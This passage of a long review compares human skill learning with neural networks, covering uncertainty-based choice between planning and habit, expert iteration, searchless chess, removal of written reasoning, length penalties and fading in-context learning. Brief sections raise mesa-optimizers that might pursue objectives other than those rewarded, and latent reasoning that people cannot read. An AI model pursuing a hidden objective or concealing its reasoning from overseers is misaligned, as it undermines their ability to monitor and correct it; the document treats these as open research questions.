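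*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports a related pattern. People revised their beliefs too much when signals were noisy and the environment was stable, and tended to revise them too little in unstable environments. A mapping tuned to average conditions would produce this pattern, but so would any tendency to overlook how conditions differ. The study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

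### Uncertainty and the choice between systems

Someone with both a slow computation and a stored answer needs a way to choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain relies on whichever is less uncertain. They drew on reinforcement learning, the theory of how to learn actions that lead to reward. In their model, one system plans by working through a tree of possible actions and consequences. The other caches values, meaning that it stores a single number for the long-run reward that usually follows each action in each situation.

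Planning and cached values lead to different behavior when a reward loses its value. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food tray. They feed it the same food until it has had enough, or pair the food with illness, and then test it without giving any food. A rat that plans should press less because its plan ends in food it no longer wants, while a rat that uses cached values should keep pressing because those values don't specify which food follows.

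After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers loses its value. After extensive training with one lever and one kind of food, they keep pressing. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods still adjust after extensive training. Entering the food tray also remains sensitive to the food's value, although there is less evidence for this.

Daw and colleagues explain these exceptions by the way uncertainty builds up in each system. Planning makes good use of limited experience because each new fact immediately affects every plan that depends on it, but every step of the search adds error. Looking up a cached value adds no error, though learning these values takes more experience because information about a reward spreads only gradually from later actions to earlier ones. Neither system's uncertainty falls to zero, because the world may change and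 old experience slowly becomes irrelevant.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. After n trials, let the uncertainties be:

planning: 1/n + 0.01 × (number of steps to the reward)

caching: 4/n + 0.015

Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so after 600 trials its cached value becomes less uncertain than its planned value. Entering the tray is one step away, and there the planned value remains less uncertain however long training lasts. With two actions and two foods, each gets a smaller share of recent experience. If this raises the constant for caching from 0.015 to 0.03, the planned value remains less uncertain for the lever too.

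Lesion studies in rats support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to the food's value even after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive to it even after moderate training. These results show that each system can substitute for the other, but they do not show that the brain chooses between them by comparing uncertainties.

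Later models of human choice estimate each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors and give the more reliable system more influence. This is easier to compute than a full estimate of uncertainty. But neither measure would help an overtrained rat in the test. The rat receives no food, so its caching system gets no evidence that the food is now worth less, and the cached value still appears reliable. The caching system can therefore stay in control even though its value is wrong, for the same reason that everyday slips occur when a strong habit produces little conflict.

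### When a stored answer pays

Daw and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two systems. In their account, the effort of planning matters mainly because cutting a search short makes its result less reliable. The saving in time and effort can be calculated separately. Suppose a search takes 10 units of effort, looking up a stored answer takes 1, and learning the mapping takes 900. If every case is familiar, the mapping saves 9 units per case and makes up for the effort of learning it after 100 cases.

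New cases need both, because the learner first consults the mapping and then has to search anyway, at a cost of 11. If u is the share of new cases, the average cost is 1 + 10u, and the number of cases needed to recover the investment is:

N = 900 / (9 − 10u)

| Share of new cases | Average cost | Saving per case | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 225 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 | 900 |
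| 90% | 10 | 0 | It never pays |

Varied mapping in Shiffrin and Schneider's search task is like the bottom of this table, because a stored response is useless on most trials.

The calculation assumes that the learner recognizes new cases without effort or mistakes. If checking for novelty adds 1 unit per case, the mapping takes 300 cases to break even when half are new, and it never does once 80% are. Missed cases can add more. Suppose instead that checking adds nothing and half the cases are new, but the learner mistakes 5% of those for familiar ones, with a penalty of 100 units for each wrong answer. The average per case rises from 6 units to 8.25, and the mapping takes about 514 cases to break even. With a penalty of 170, it never does. The overtrained rat and the experts who missed the shorter checkmate both suggest that the hard part can be recognizing when a stored answer is no longer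 good enough.

For people, by contrast, learning may take less extra effort than it seems to, because they have to solve the early problems anyway and, in theories such as Logan's, each solution leaves a memory with little further effort. The added burden is mostly storage and interference. Gershman and Goodman point out that storing a complex result saves more computation but takes up more memory, and that a learner should favour results that come up often or can serve as parts of other answers. The question of which results are worth keeping also arises in chunking and production compilation.

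### Amortization and practice

Learning a mapping from problems to answers is worthwhile when similar problems recur, and people get faster at a consistent task when they repeat it. Both the learned mapping and the practiced skill produce errors on cases that look familiar but need a different answer. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants made such errors after the targets and distractors swapped roles.

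The comparison holds less well for accuracy. By definition, the best approximation for each case is at least as good as the amortized one, so the machine-learning model gives up accuracy to gain speed. But practised people are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners. One explanation is that a beginner's search makes mistakes and stops early, like the planning system in Daw and colleagues' theory, so a stored answer can be better than the search it replaces.

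The link to the brain is weaker still, because no brain study discussed so far shows that frontoparietal activity is the search that practice amortizes. These areas also respond when people remember items, follow a new rule or rate their own confidence. Their activity also falls with practice on the n-back task, where people cannot store the answers. A fall in activity may therefore mean that people hold the instructions in mind with less effort or check themselves less often, rather than that a learned mapping has replaced a search.

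A better test would use a planning task in which the experimenter controls how many options people must compare. If the control areas carry out the search, their activity early in practice should increase with the number of options, even among trials with equal response times. After long practice, that relationship should disappear for familiar problems and return for new ones. Stimulating those areas should then disrupt choices on new problems much more than on familiar ones.

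## Training neural networks to do without explicit search

Programmers build the search and the network in a game-playing program as separate parts, so they can easily switch off the search and leave everything else running, which nobody can do in people. They can train the network to imitate the search, then remove the search and see how well the network plays alone.

### Search as a teacher

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described expert iteration, a loop in which a neural network and a tree search improve each other. A tree search tries out moves, then the replies to those moves, then the replies to the replies. Each round of the loop has four steps:

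1. The network plays games against itself, choosing moves without search. This supplies a set of positions.
2. From each position, the search simulates thousands of possible games. It starts with the moves that the network favours and gradually concentrates on those that lead to wins.
3. The researchers train the network to reproduce the result of the search, which is the share of simulations that began with each move.
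4. The search starts again with the improved network.

The network has most influence early in a search. In this version, the search picks the next move to simulate by comparing scores:

score = average result so far + bonus for little-tried moves + 100p / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the move, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. If p is 0.6, the last term is 60 before the first try, 0.6 after 99 tries and 0.006 after 9,999. The average result lies between 0 and 1, so by then the simulations easily outweigh the network's initial probability.

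Anthony and colleagues tested the loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They began with an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After training on about 400,000 of its moves, a network playing without search won 87 of 162 games against it, so the two played about equally well. When this network guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the ordinary search. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

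Later in training, networks without search easily beat earlier versions that used it. The search had also improved by then, because it always started from the latest network. In theories of practice where the basal ganglia or prefrontal cortex train a faster pathway, that pathway catches up while the region training it stays about as good as it was. In expert iteration, a better network also improves the search, so there is reason to drop the search only once it no longer improves on the network's choices.

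*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, as a loop of the same kind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a version of AlphaZero depends on search when it plays chess, and did the same for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. Both programs have a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. The value network can play alone by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best move, without looking further ahead.

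The table gives each player's Elo rating in a tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved.

| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777; 56.1% | 1992; 82.0% | 2470; 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292; 88.6% | 2418; 95.9% | 2858; 99.6% |

If two players' Elo ratings differ by d, the weaker one should score about 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. AlphaZero's policy network should therefore score about 2% of the points against the full program, and Leela's about 4%.

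Leela's value network plays almost as well without search as AlphaZero does with it, so a better network can make up for the lack of search. But search still adds 440 points to Leela's network, not much less than the 478 it adds to AlphaZero's. The two programs differ in too many ways to compare these figures precisely, but search clearly still helps a stronger network.

### Chess without looking ahead

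Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own neural networks to play chess without search. They used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to evaluate positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates in total. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

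The network plays by rating each legal move and choosing the one with the highest rating. It reached an Elo of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It cannot have memorized most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

This "searchless" player still compares candidate moves when it makes a decision, which is explicit search in the broad sense, although it never works out what happens after a move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller network to name the best move directly, without rating the alternatives. With equal amounts of training data, this network was about 250 Elo points weaker, so it would score roughly 19% against the one that rates every move. The researchers suspect the training data is the cause, because the name of the best move carries less information than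 a rating. If so, comparing moves contributes little by itself, but they did not test this.

The network played much worse than its teacher, Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, the network had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish had 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. Chess masters who studied the network's games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited. The network's rating may be higher against people because they exploit such mistakes less often, but the gap may also reflect differences between the human and program rating pools.

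Winning positions caused another problem. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or twenty. The network could therefore switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes failed to win as a result. To address this, the researchers brought back search by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated them all above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network also received only the current position as input, so it could not plan to avoid the draw that results when a position occurs three times.

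The network also plays worse from unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, a smaller version's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, and a search would apply them equally well from any starting position. People who had practised alphabet arithmetic had a similar difficulty when Logan gave them new letters, but they could go back to counting, while the network had no slower method to use.

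Removing search saves less time than one might expect. The largest network took 57 milliseconds per position, against about 1,525 for its teacher, Stockfish. But Stockfish had already run for the equivalent of 8,864 days to analyze the training data, so the network would have to choose about 520 million moves to recover that time, even ignoring the time needed to train it. Leela with search took 116 milliseconds and was over 500 points stronger than the network. At least in chess, a short search guided by a good network seems a better tradeoff than no search.

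### Removing written steps from language models

A language model can work on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps may involve search, as when someone solves a puzzle by trial and error, or they may follow a fixed procedure without comparing candidates, as in long multiplication on paper. Removing the written steps does not necessarily remove the computation, because the network still uses many layers to produce each word of its answer.

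An early attempt, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to write out its reasoning and another to predict the first network's internal states without writing anything out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. To multiply 12 by 34, a network first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers delete the first symbol of the intermediate step and continue training until the network can get the answer without it. They then delete the next symbol, and repeat this until only the answer is left.

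With this method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. It answered 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out its working, typically 246 tokens (the words, parts of words or digits that a model reads and writes). After ordinary training on questions and answers, the same network got none right. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, but the training set had only 808,000 problems, so the network, unlike Logan's learners, learned a general procedure instead of memorizing answers.

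The network did worse if the researchers removed 16 symbols of working per pass through the data instead of 8, or if they removed the symbols at the end first. With eleven-digit numbers, it could not learn to answer without writing out any steps, but it still got over 70% right when it wrote only some of them, at four times the speed of full working. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity. The network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before each digit of the answer, so long calculations may not fit.

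The results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The last column below shows what share of the benefit from written steps remained after the steps were removed.

| | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Written steps | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |

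Phi-3 gained the most from writing out its reasoning steps, but it kept the least of that gain when the steps were removed. This makes it hard to treat gradually removing written steps as a general way to move reasoning inside a network. Different word problems require different steps, while every nine-digit multiplication follows the same plan.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to ordinary practice. They compare it to the way a driver plans a new route with effort and later drives it without thinking. A language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, answered questions by a slow method with several steps or prompts. The researchers kept the answers that stayed the same when they repeated or slightly altered the question, discarded the steps, and trained the same model to give those answers directly.

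| Task | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answering trivia despite a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with people on which of two answers is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solving GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

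The slow method for judging answers most resembles a search. The model lists several criteria, scores both answers on each one and combines the scores. This took over 2,000 tokens, while the trained model used four, and its judgments matched people's more often.

A student model can outperform its teacher here because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. Some of the gain also doesn't depend on the slow method. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter task, filtered in the same way, its accuracy still rose from 30% to 69.5%. Perhaps the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn what kind of answer was required.

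Training did not help on the word problems. The researchers had only 7,461 questions to train on, and 43% of the answers were wrong. Deng and colleagues used 378,000 problems, so the quantity and quality of the data may explain part of the difference. How the written steps are removed also matters. In Deng's experiment, GPT-2 Small solved 13% of the problems after training on answers alone and 30% after training that gradually removed the steps, with the same set of problems in both cases. The network seems to need the written steps to learn a computation it can later do without them.

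More recent methods use latent reasoning, in which the network feeds its internal states back into itself instead of turning them into words, so nobody can read the steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) sorts these methods by what guides their training. Coconut learns only from the final answer, while CODI learns from a whole written solution. SIM-CoT itself uses a training signal for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. These networks still use extra computation when they answer, so measuring only the length of the text would wrongly suggest that the reasoning had gone, and brain scans can mislead in the same way.

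### Charging for length

Developers can penalize written reasoning instead of removing it. A speed penalty is any training pressure against longer computation. For language models, the simplest form subtracts a small amount per token from the reward.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested such a penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the model wrote about 60% less on all four sets of arithmetic problems:

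| Problem set | Tokens | Accuracy | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.3 → 17.7 | 97.8% → 83.9% | 14% |
| SVAMP | 40.1 → 16.6 | 64.3% → 54.3% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9% → 35.6% | 34% |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 → 39.5 | 15.3% → 8.1% | 47% |

Accuracy fell by a larger proportion on harder problems, although the cuts in length were similar. MultiArith and SVAMP also overlapped with the model's earlier training data, so familiarity, as well as ease, may have limited the drop in accuracy on them.

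On GSM8K, the average reward before this training would have been 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147. Afterwards it was 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209, so the trained model scored higher despite being less accurate. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the original model would have scored higher. Developers who care about accuracy therefore have good reason to keep the penalty small.

Other penalties shorten reasoning without this loss. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then penalizes the least useful steps most. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, while accuracy rose by 5.7%. The Llama experiment shortened reasoning by about as much but lowered accuracy. The stepwise method is more selective, but the models also differed in how much unnecessary reasoning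 they wrote to begin with. Large reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, often keep writing after they have done the useful work. The small Llama model wrote fewer than 80 tokens on a typical GSM8K problem, so it had little to cut.

This kind of shortening resembles the efficiency account of practice, because the model still reasons step by step but leaves out unnecessary steps. Training a model to answer directly, without intermediate steps, is closer to the withdrawal of frontoparietal control.

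Uniform length penalties cause trouble partly because problems differ in how much reasoning they need. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines a common reward in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a length penalty and a wrong answer earns 0. It identifies a mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one reason such rewards often lower accuracy. At 0.005 per token, as in the Llama experiment, another 100 tokens would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points to offset the added penalty. A few lines of working can do that for an easy sum, but the same amount may add only 5 points on a hard problem.

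According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), some developers now adjust the penalty for long answers. The Adaptive Length Penalty has the model attempt each training problem several times and penalizes long answers more heavily on easy problems, meaning those that most attempts solve. Another method, L1, states in the prompt how many tokens the model should use and penalizes departures from that number during training.

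### Extra computation for hard problems

While some researchers shorten reasoning, others train models to spend more computation before they answer. Deng and colleagues report that in 2024, GPT-4 solved 44% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it wrote out its steps. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared ordinary language models with models tuned for longer reasoning. It tested nine models on tasks that could benefit from step-by-step work, including mathematics, planning calendars, finding routes and problems for which no fast general method is known.

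For some of these problems, a network may be unable to learn a stored response however much it is trained. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied cryptarithms, puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden mapping between symbols. A program solves them by backtracking, which means it tries an assignment, follows the consequences and returns to an earlier choice when it finds a contradiction. Language models trained on written solutions became almost perfect at predicting the next token when given the correct preceding tokens, but they solved only 1% to 7% of new puzzles when they had to write the solution themselves.

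The proposed explanation is that the written solutions looked like derivations, but no chain of forward steps leads to the mapping. The models therefore copied the form without doing the search, which requires keeping track of what they have tried and recognizing when an attempt has failed. This may be too pessimistic about written reasoning in general, since a model can write down its failed attempts and refer back to them. But it shows how a network can closely imitate the text of a search without having learned to search, so fluent written reasoning is not good evidence that a network searches internally.

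Developers are increasingly combining short and long reasoning. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained smaller models on a larger model's answers. With direct answers only, responses were 27 times shorter than with full reasoning, but accuracy was 4.6% lower. With full reasoning for difficult questions and direct answers for easy ones, accuracy was 1.3% higher than with full reasoning throughout, though still only 38.9%. This small gain suggests that more reasoning is not always better.

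*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) likewise combines modes of reasoning of very different lengths in one model, and warns that pushing too hard for brevity can damage reasoning on complex tasks. Such training rewards a network for answering familiar problems directly and keeping its slower method for the rest. This is roughly what practised people do, and it fits the break-even calculation for stored answers.

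Such a network still has to distinguish hard problems from easy ones. During training, the Adaptive Length Penalty can measure difficulty by checking the model's attempts against the correct answer. Once the model is in use, that measurement is unavailable, and the model has to estimate from the problem itself how much reasoning it needs. It could get this wrong, much as the chess experts did when they missed the shorter checkmate. Training might also leave a search running inside the network that neither the programmer nor the written text would reveal. Finding out would require looking at the network's internal activity.

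## In-context learning that fades with further training

Researchers can deliberately remove search or written reasoning from a network, but a network can also lose a flexible method simply because its training continues. The best-studied case is in-context learning, in which a network uses examples in its current input, as when a language model learns the meaning of an invented word from the prompt. In-weights learning instead uses what training has stored in the network's parameters.

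### One sequence, two ways to answer

Suppose a transformer sees a handwritten character A with the label 24, a character B with the label 25, and then a different drawing of A, which it has to label. It can find the matching drawing in the sequence and copy its label. Or, if A has had the same label throughout training, it can answer from its parameters. Both methods give 24, so researchers tell them apart with sequences that never occur in training:

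| Sequence | Answer from context | Answer from parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training: A = 24, B = 25, then A | 24 | 24 |
| New labels: A = 0, B = 1, then A | 0 | 24 |
| No match: C = 31, D = 47, then A | None | 24 |
| Swapped labels: A = 25, B = 24, then A | 25 | 24 |

In Shiffrin and Schneider's terms, the training sequences have a consistent mapping. The mapping would be varied if the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next.

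### Learned optimization or lookup

Some tasks require a network to work out a rule from its input instead of copying a label. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next value in artificial sequences. They proposed that the network fits a small model to each sequence as it reads, by reducing this error:

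L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is a value in the sequence, and Φ is the number that turns each value into a prediction of the next. Gradient descent changes Φ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A single step of size η, starting from Φ = 0, gives this prediction for the value after the current one, s:

prediction = η Σ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢ × s)

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. It compares the current value with each earlier one by multiplying them, weights the value that followed each earlier one by that product, and adds up the results. For the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, the sum is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.156, and multiplying it by a step size of 0.8 gives the correct next value, 0.125.

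This calculation requires each value alongside the one before it. In the trained networks, the researchers could read the previous value from the first layer's output. They call the procedure a mesa-optimizer because it arose through training without anyone building it in.

The label "mesa-optimization" is rather strong for a single step of gradient descent, which reduces an error but compares no candidate answers. An earlier paper in this line of work, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), warned that its findings probably explain only part of a complex process. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that it does not perform ordinary gradient descent in general. A review of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring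 Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), considers the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks, but notes that researchers have barely tested harder ones and need better ways to tell mesa-optimization from other in-context learning.

Later mathematical results make the label easier to apply but less informative. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, show that standard attention can classify examples by one step of a more flexible kind of gradient descent. Their formula scores each label by summing the similarity between the query and the examples with that label, so the same calculation is both a step of optimization and a vote among similar examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to its parameters, but this equivalence does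 not require the network to represent any objective.

The network can label the handwritten characters by finding a matching example in its context and copying that example's label. If in-context learning fades on this task, the network has lost a general way of using new information, but not necessarily an optimizer.

### The rise and fall

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave their networks eight labelled drawings before each query. Three showed the same character as the query, so the context always contained the answer. They used 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each, and ran most experiments for 50 million training steps.

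Accuracy with new labels rose and then declined until in-context learning had disappeared. Accuracy on the no-match test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training in the same setting after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and in-context learning appeared permanent.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the network gives up copying, even though it solves the task, because attention never picks out the matching drawing perfectly, which always leaves a little uncertainty. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from 0.010 to 0.001, although the answer is correct either way. A stored label could therefore keep lowering the loss after accuracy has reached 100%.

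Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. The decline was slower when there were more characters, and when a few characters were common and many were rare, as words are in natural language. When this skew was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the decline for as long as training ran, but the networks then stored few or no answers. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning faded again and nothing replaced it. The moderate penalty probably works because copying from context needs smaller parameters than storing 1,600 labels. Penalizing the layers where earlier research locates stored facts also helped, but penalizing only the attention layers did not.

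### Competition and cooperation

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer network and identified what replaced in-context learning. The network had stored which label belongs to each drawing, but still had to find that label in the context and copy it. In sequences such as C = 24, B = 25, then A, where no earlier drawing matches the query but the correct label is present, it chose the right one of the two labels 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing, it did barely better than chance.

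The two strategies use mostly the same parts of the network. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches each drawing to the label that follows it, and the second layer copies the label whose drawing matches the query. Later in training, the first layer stops attaching drawings to labels, and the second layer copies the label that training has linked to the query. The second layer itself hardly changes. Putting its final version into copies of the network from earlier in training barely affected how those copies behaved.

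This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When labels changed at random between sequences, only in-context learning could work, and a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. In-context learning therefore seems to arise early because it can use parts that training is building for the slower, stored strategy. But if that strategy was complete first, in-context learning never appeared.

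Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a simplified loss:

loss = (context loss + μ) × stored loss + α × overlap

The overlap term is positive when the parts unique to each strategy are both present, so the strategies compete. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the first term to zero and the one learned faster prevails, but if μ is positive, only the stored strategy can do so. In a simulation where the stored strategy was slower to learn, in-context learning appeared and then faded.

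The model predicts that in-context learning will last if it is faster and no less accurate. An experiment tested this by making the matching drawing in the context identical to the query, so the network no longer had to match two different drawings of A. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one, which supports the idea that imperfect matching caused the original decline.

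### Forgetting on purpose

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested flexibility with words the network had never seen, a stricter test than copying a label for a familiar character. A reader can tell from "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun. The researchers examined MultiBERTs, language models trained on books and Wikipedia, at many points in their training. They replaced the noun and adjective with random vectors and used a small classifier to read the part of speech from the network's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance.

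Forgetting preserved this ability in the researchers' artificial version of the task, but L2 regularization did not. To make the network forget, they reset its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, every 1,000 steps. The network could no longer rely on stored facts about particular words, so it kept working out their roles from the sentence. However, it also could not store useful facts about common words.

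Anand and colleagues therefore also tried resetting the embeddings only during the first part of training. The network then answered from memory for common words and from context for rare or new ones, and resetting for longer made it rely more on context. They loosely compare these two ways of answering to fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people. In a small test with GPT-2, they replaced about 10% of the words with random vectors during further training, and the model became much better at simple logical arguments about unfamiliar words. They did not try the method in the full training of a large language model.

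### When context remains useful

Fading is not inevitable. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, a different group from the 2022 one, argue that it depends on which method ends up more accurate. In their model, a gate learns to use whichever predictor has the lower error on each kind of input. With C possible labels and N examples of an input, a good stored predictor has an extra loss of at most roughly:

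(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N

With ten labels, this is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.004 after 10,000. The error from context does not shrink this way, because irrelevant examples always add some noise. If that error stays at 0.05, the stored answer is better after about 570 examples. An input that makes up a tenth of the data reaches that point after about 5,700 sequences, and one that makes up a thousandth reaches it after about 570,000. In the group's experiments, in-context learning did fade sooner for common classes, so for a while networks used memory for common classes and context for rare ones.

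In-context learning persisted when the researchers added enough noise to make stored answers unreliable. They also tested cases in which in-context learning and stored answers could both be perfectly accurate. With artificial data and a single, relevant example in the context, they saw no fading after millions of training steps. With handwritten characters and two examples in the context, one of them relevant, in-context learning weakened but did not vanish.

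With very noisy drawings, networks still lost in-context learning as the dataset grew, even though a network trained to use stored answers never became more accurate than one trained to use context. This result fits their theory badly and means that final accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Chan and colleagues also trained Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on the home cities of eight people. They then wrote in the prompt that each person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The retrained model gave the memorized city for two people, a garbled name for two others and Kjheergg for the remaining four. Stored answers can therefore override context in a real language model, but the researchers forced the model to memorize a few facts and did not measure the effect of long, ordinary training.

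### The number of different tasks

More variety in the training tasks makes stored answers harder to learn. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a network needs before it can solve new tasks. Each task was a hidden linear rule that turned eight input numbers into one output, and the network had to infer the rule from up to 16 noisy examples.

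A network can compare the examples with the rules from its training and average the ones that fit best, or it can calculate a rule from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method. If a version with one input number was trained only on slopes of 1 and 3, and the new slope is 5, averaging can never give a slope above 3. With the noise level in the experiment, ridge regression gives a slope of 4 after one exact example (an input of 1 and an output of 5) and 4.7 after four such examples.

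The change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000). More data per task made the network behave more like the mixture of stored rules below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Even above the threshold, the stored rules would have given a slightly lower training loss. Weight decay, which favours smaller parameters, lowered the threshold. Larger networks had a higher threshold, presumably because they could store more rules.

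Fading appeared here too, in a smaller network trained on up to about 1,000 tasks. Its predictions came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. Doubling the number of tasks delayed this turning point by about 39%. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the predictions kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Training for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar learning curves, but the experiments with characters are a reason not to assume that the general method would last forever.

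Two later papers try to explain both the threshold and the fading. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes them to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. It also finds fading in networks that never develop the matching-and-copying circuit, so competition over that circuit cannot be the general cause. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one, and a network passes close to it while still underfitting its training data, which would explain why the network generalizes only for a while.

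### Comparison with practice in people

People and networks both come to rely on stored answers when the same problems recur, and greater variety delays the change. But people can return to the slower method without retraining, as Logan's participants did with new letters, whereas a network that has lost in-context learning fails when the labels are new. Retraining might restore the ability quickly in the two-layer network, because its shared second layer survived.

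The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because most of them trained on only one task. Someone who practises alphabet arithmetic for an hour spends the rest of the day solving other problems. Shiffrin and Schneider's most practised participants also had regular varied-mapping trials. A fairer test would regularly mix sequences with random labels into the network's training, so that losing in-context learning would always raise the training loss.

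Ordinary text provides some of this variety. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that its many rare words might explain why nobody had reported such fading in large language models. But the MultiBERTs also learned from ordinary text, and they still lost the ability to handle words they had never seen. Variety in the training data may therefore protect only the kinds of flexibility that the data regularly requires.

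## Search found inside trained networks

In the experiments on in-context learning, researchers could tell which method a network was using by giving it new labels. Search is harder to recognize from behaviour. A network that finds the winning move in a chess position may have worked out its consequences, or it may have learned that such positions usually call for that kind of move. Researchers have to examine and alter the network's internal activity to tell which it did.

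Someone who says that a network searches could be making any of three claims:

- The network represents future states, such as the move it will make after the opponent replies.
- It compares alternatives, as explicit search requires.
- It pursues an objective of its own, as a mesa-optimizer does, which might not be the one its developers rewarded.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. For example, a network could represent a single future move because the position resembles familiar ones, without considering any others.

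### Reading and changing a plan

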